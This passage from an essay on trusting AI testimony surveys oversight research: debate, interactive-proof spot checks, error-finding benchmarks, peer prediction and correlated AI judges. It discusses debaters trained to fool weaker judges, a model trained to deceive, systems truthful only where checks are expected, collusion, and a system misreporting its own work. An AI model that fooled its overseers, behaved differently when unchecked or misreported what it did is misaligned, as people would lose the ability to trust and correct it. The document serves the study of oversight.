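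Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, GPT-3.5 was right 75% of the time, while people who could consult it were right only 69% of the time. In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of things to look into, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time.

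Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. Some increase in confidence is reasonable in that case. If a search exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one, someone who is 75% confident and finds nothing should become about 79% confident. But she may become much more confident than that if she doesn't realise how weak her search was.

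Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tried. Experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions were likely to help a layperson find its mistakes. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model would probably write better suggestions, though its mistakes might also be harder to find.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. The method works as follows:

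1. Two equally capable systems take opposite sides of a question.
2. Each presents its case and tries to expose mistakes in the other's.
3. A person, or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and picks a winner.
4. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the winner.

The official might read one system's defence of the forecast and another's objection that the same liver enzyme breaks down both medicines. She wouldn't have thought of the enzyme, but she can look it up. She can judge the forecast without trusting either system, as long as she trusts that the opponent would have found any serious flaw and been able to make her see it.

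Debate therefore assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is always true, or that the two debating systems will be equally capable. Researchers also worry about obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case whose flaw is extremely hard to find.

People seem to judge claims better after a debate than after hearing one side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, either after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or after talking to a single copy that argued for a randomly assigned side. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with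 the single adviser. Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views but only 4.7 among sceptics, and the smaller advantage could have been due to chance. The final version of the paper adds claims about climate change and reports an overall advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

When people began with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only about half of them still had the right answer at the end.

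*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study with a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the basic experiment, a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

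This is progress, but each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not much better than chance. GPT-5.2 chose the right answer 85% of the time before it read any debate. Someone with a question about supersonic aircraft would have done far better to ask GPT-5.2 and believe its answer, provided it had no reason to mislead her.

Recchia and colleagues raise a related objection to tests like these. An adviser that argues for a random side is right half the time, so anyone who believes it will do badly, whereas a real assistant gives its own answer and is usually right. They knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped people do better than hearing a leading model's own answer. The random adviser is a fairer comparison if a system may be trying to mislead its overseer. In that case, a more capable adviser is worse for the overseer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), the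 longer version of their paper, cites a 2024 finding that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

Debate has a less consistent effect on AI judges. In the study by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could have been chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In this study, one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked much less for itself after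 seeing the criticism, which it treated as testimony and summarised instead of verifying.

With only five pairings, this is more a hypothesis than a finding, but the theories of testimony would lead us to expect it. Debate can replace trust in a speaker only if the judge checks some of what the debaters tell her. If she just picks the more impressive debater, she is still taking somebody's word. The official can look up a liver enzyme, but if the dispute depends on a chemical simulation she can't follow, the debate won't enable her to check the answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the systems cooperate instead, narrowing their disagreement to points simple enough for a weak judge to verify.

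Debate can also teach a system to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues describe an experiment in which training debaters against a weaker AI judge made their mathematical answers more accurate but also taught them tricks that fooled the judge.

### Spot-checking a single system

Chen and colleagues wanted a method that would work with a single AI system, even a dishonest one. They adapted interactive proofs, a technique from cryptography in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier. The verifier should accept true claims and, with high probability, reject false ones.

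The older techniques require a task that a computer can carry out from start to finish. Many AI tasks also depend on human judgment, which nobody can write down as a program. Chen and colleagues treat the human expert as an "oracle", a black box that answers questions. In outline, their method works like this:

1. The AI system carries out the task and lists every question it needed the expert to answer, with the answers.
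2. It sends the verifier a checksum, a short code calculated from the list, which makes it hard to change the list later.
3. In a series of exchanges, the system proves that its conclusion follows from the list. The verifier needs to read only a few entries, and the system doesn't know in advance which ones.
4. The system also proves that these were the questions the task called for, and the expert answers them herself. If the system's answers were wrong, the verifier rejects the claim.

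Random checks work only if the task is robust, meaning the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the expert's answers were wrong. Suppose a cheating system would have to falsify at least 1% of the answers to change the conclusion. A random check of 300 answers would miss every false one only about 5% of the time, and a check of 460 only about 1%. But if one false answer among 10,000 could change the conclusion, the expert would have to check nearly all of them.

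Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depended on every answer wouldn't mean much. The assumption doesn't fit their own example of a long legal contract very well, since one bad clause can ruin a contract. Their suggestion to ask several people each question and take the majority answer would correct careless answers, but the contract would still depend on every clause.

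The official's forecast may be robust if it averages over thousands of patient records, because a few misread records would hardly change it, but it isn't robust if it depends on one assumption about how the two medicines interact. She would need to know which is the case before relying on spot checks.

The method also assumes that the verifier carries out the protocol correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who questions a model herself and may make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a correctly performed check would pass a false claim and how often she performs a check wrongly. If the first rate is 30% and the second is 10%, a false claim has at most a 40% chance of passing one check and about a 1% chance of passing five independent checks. But she would have a 41% chance of mishandling at least one of the five, so she might reject many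 true claims if a single failed check were enough for rejection.

### Looking for one mistake

People can often confirm that an answer contains a particular mistake even when they couldn't have produced the answer or checked all of it. For example, someone who can't follow a 50-page proof may still be able to see that a counterexample refutes a claim on page 12. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare AI systems on questions too hard for people to grade.

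1. A model writes a question together with its own answer, and other models look for mistakes in both. If they find one, the question is dropped from the test.
2. A different model answers the question.
3. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or points to a specific mistake in it, such as a failed calculation.
4. A panel of other models votes on whether the mistake is real. If they disagree, a person decides that one point.

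Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models. The resulting rankings were stable and correlated with the models' scores on ordinary tests. The rankings stayed much the same when weaker models replaced the human judges.

The method assumes that wrong answers contain mistakes that somebody can point to and a judge can check without reading the rest. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes matters of taste, and that surviving criticism does not prove an answer correct. Survival is stronger evidence when the critics are better at finding mistakes. If an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and the critics expose 90% of wrong answers and never discredit a right one, an answer that survives has a 91% chance of being right. If they expose only 30% of wrong answers, the chance is 59%. Testers could estimate a critic's success rate by planting mistakes, but a planted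 mistake may be easier to find than one a capable system makes on its own.

A critic might show the official that the forecast counted a patient twice. But a forecast without such mistakes can still be wrong, because the medicines may interact in a way that doesn't appear in any existing record.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Peer prediction doesn't require anyone to check an answer. The slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) explain the idea with a geometry puzzle. If a circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3, how many times does it rotate? Most people say three, but the answer is four. Someone who knows this can probably guess that other people will say three, whereas someone who says three is unlikely to guess that anybody will say four. So a person who knows no geometry could pick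 out the better informed of the two by asking each to predict the other's answer.

This simple version works only if people are honest. The version for AI systems rewards them for honesty:

1. Several systems answer the same question.
2. Another model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely system B was to give the answer it gave.
3. The weaker model sees system A's answer and makes the estimate again.
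4. A's score rises if its answer improved the estimate and falls if it made the estimate worse.
5. The systems swap roles until each has received a score with every other.

The score is the natural logarithm of the later estimate minus that of the earlier one. A gains about 0.69 points if its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, and loses the same amount if its answer lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%. The weaker model earns points for accurate estimates, so the scoring also rewards it for honesty.

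Qiu and colleagues trained a small Llama model to deceive, then retrained it on answers that peer prediction had scored highly. It regained most of the accuracy it had lost, even though the model making the estimates was about sixty times smaller. They also tried the usual approach, asking an AI model to judge answers directly. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, its scores were worse than random guessing at identifying the honest ones. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

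The guarantee assumes that all the systems start with the same beliefs about how likely various answers are. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied group can make up for differences in these beliefs, but they leave open the possibility that the systems will collude. If all the systems swapped "yes" and "no", their answers would predict each other as well as before. Even without collusion, a misconception that most of the systems share can lower the score for a correct answer. If one system answers the puzzle correctly, a weak model may become less confident that the others will say three, and the system will lose points.

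Peer prediction also gives a system no incentive to reveal information that no other system has, because that information can't help predict what the others will say. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group larger and more varied, so that no system can be sure it alone has the information, but they call this a heuristic, not a robust solution. This gap is serious for an official who consulted an AI system because it might have found something everyone else had missed.

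### When AI systems vouch for each other

In these methods, the judges are often AI models, because people are slow and expensive. An overseer who asks one AI system whether another is right faces a new form of Coady's circle, because she needs a reason to trust the system she asked.

Someone who uses one AI system to check another can avoid circular reasoning by testing the checking system on questions with known answers. Agreement between untested systems can also be evidence, as when two strangers give the same directions to a hotel, but only if their mistakes are independent.

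Suppose two AI systems each misjudge 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and both affirm a claim that was as likely to be true as false before they answered. If their errors are independent, they will both affirm 405 of every 500 true claims and 5 of every 500 false ones, so the claim is about 99% likely to be true. If each system shares 60% of the other's errors, they will both affirm 430 of the 500 true claims and 30 of the 500 false ones. The probability then falls to about 93%, compared with 90% if only one system had been consulted.

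| How often the second system repeats the first one's errors | Chance that a claim both affirm is true |
| --- | --- |
| 10% (independent errors) | 99% |
| 30% | 97% |
| 60% | 93% |
| 100% | 90% |

Real systems do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. (The 60% in the example is a different measure, how often one system is wrong when the other is.) The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even if different companies had built them. So overseers can't assume that more accurate models will judge more independently.

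In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user who didn't know the law couldn't have told which model that was.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

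*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5.

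Errors that every judge shares are the hardest to catch. Overseers often look more closely when judges disagree, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a shared error produces no disagreement. If every model had learned from the same mistaken textbook that two types of medicine don't interact, the official would get the same confident answer from all of them.

The official would do better to consult a source whose mistakes have other causes, such as a laboratory measurement or a small study in patients. A human pharmacologist may help too, though less if he learned from the same textbook. Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. She would then have to assume that the judges behave the same way on questions without trusted answers.

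### From questions with answers to questions without them

Most evidence for the oversight methods depends on the same assumption. To test whether judges are right more often after a debate, researchers have to know the right answers, so they choose questions that experts can answer and the judges can't. Nobody has shown directly that debate or peer prediction helps with questions that no one can answer, and it's hard to see how anyone could.

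The evidence still has some value. We routinely draw conclusions about cases we can't check from cases we can, as astronomers do when they use laboratory measurements of light to work out what a distant star contains. The inference is reasonable when we have no reason to expect a relevant difference between the two kinds of case. If an AI system has correctly predicted how hundreds of pairs of medicines interact, and a new pair is chemically similar to them, its record is good evidence that its prediction for the new pair is right.

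But there are reasons to expect a system's accuracy to differ between questions people can check and questions they cannot. Developers can train a system automatically on questions with known answers, so it may be better at those. Forecasts about next month, which people can soon check, may also depend on different knowledge from forecasts about the next twenty years. An overseer can investigate these differences by testing the system on increasingly difficult questions and measuring how quickly its accuracy falls.

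A system may behave differently because nobody can check its claims, and this is hard to rule out. If training rewards correct answers when people can check them and impressive answers when they can't, the system may learn to be accurate only on questions people can check and impressive on the rest, even without any plan to deceive.

More correct answers to questions that the system recognises as checkable can't settle whether it is truthful on other questions. Suppose the official thinks there is a 5% chance that the system is truthful only where it expects a check, and a 95% chance that it is truthful everywhere. Either way, it would answer the checkable questions truthfully, so even 10,000 correct answers should leave both probabilities unchanged.

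She needs a test in which the system can't tell which claims she will check. She could wait until it has made its next 1,000 predictions, then send 50 of them, chosen at random, to a laboratory. A system that misreported one prediction in ten would pass this test only about 0.5% of the time. A good result would be evidence about the other 950 predictions, since the system had no way to treat them differently. She could also ask about experiments whose results a company has not yet published. These questions would look to the system like ones that nobody could answer.

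These tests cover claims that take a lot of effort to check, but they can't include any that are impossible to check. They also work only while the system can't recognise them, and a more capable system might be better at recognising them. Many systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer could look there for signs that the system has recognised a test. This reasoning is an imperfect guide, however, because a system can also work things out without writing them down.

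### What a system reports about its own conduct

The official still has to decide whether to believe that the system read all 4,000 records. The methods above help little here. An opposing debater can't dispute the report unless it can see what the first system did. Peer prediction gives the system little reason to be honest about something that only it knows. A good record of predicting drug interactions is weak evidence that the system describes its own work accurately.

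Anti-reductionists should be cautious here too. If developers reward a system for finishing tasks, it has something to gain by reporting that it finished, whether or not it did. Burge and Hume both treated such an interest as a reason for doubt.

Reports about conduct can matter far more than this one, for example when a developer asks a model whether it shares the aims its developers tried to give it. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone judging the answer may already lean towards believing it, because the model is usually right about other things and the people around her want the answer to be yes.

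Much of what an AI system does leaves records that don't depend on what the system says. The software that runs it can log every file it opens and every command it gives, and this log is reliable as long as the system can't alter it. The official should ask for the log so that she can check part of the report. If it shows that the system opened only 3,100 of the 4,000 records, she will know that the report was false and have good reason to doubt the forecast. The log won't show whether the system took account of the records it opened, or why it gave the advice it did.
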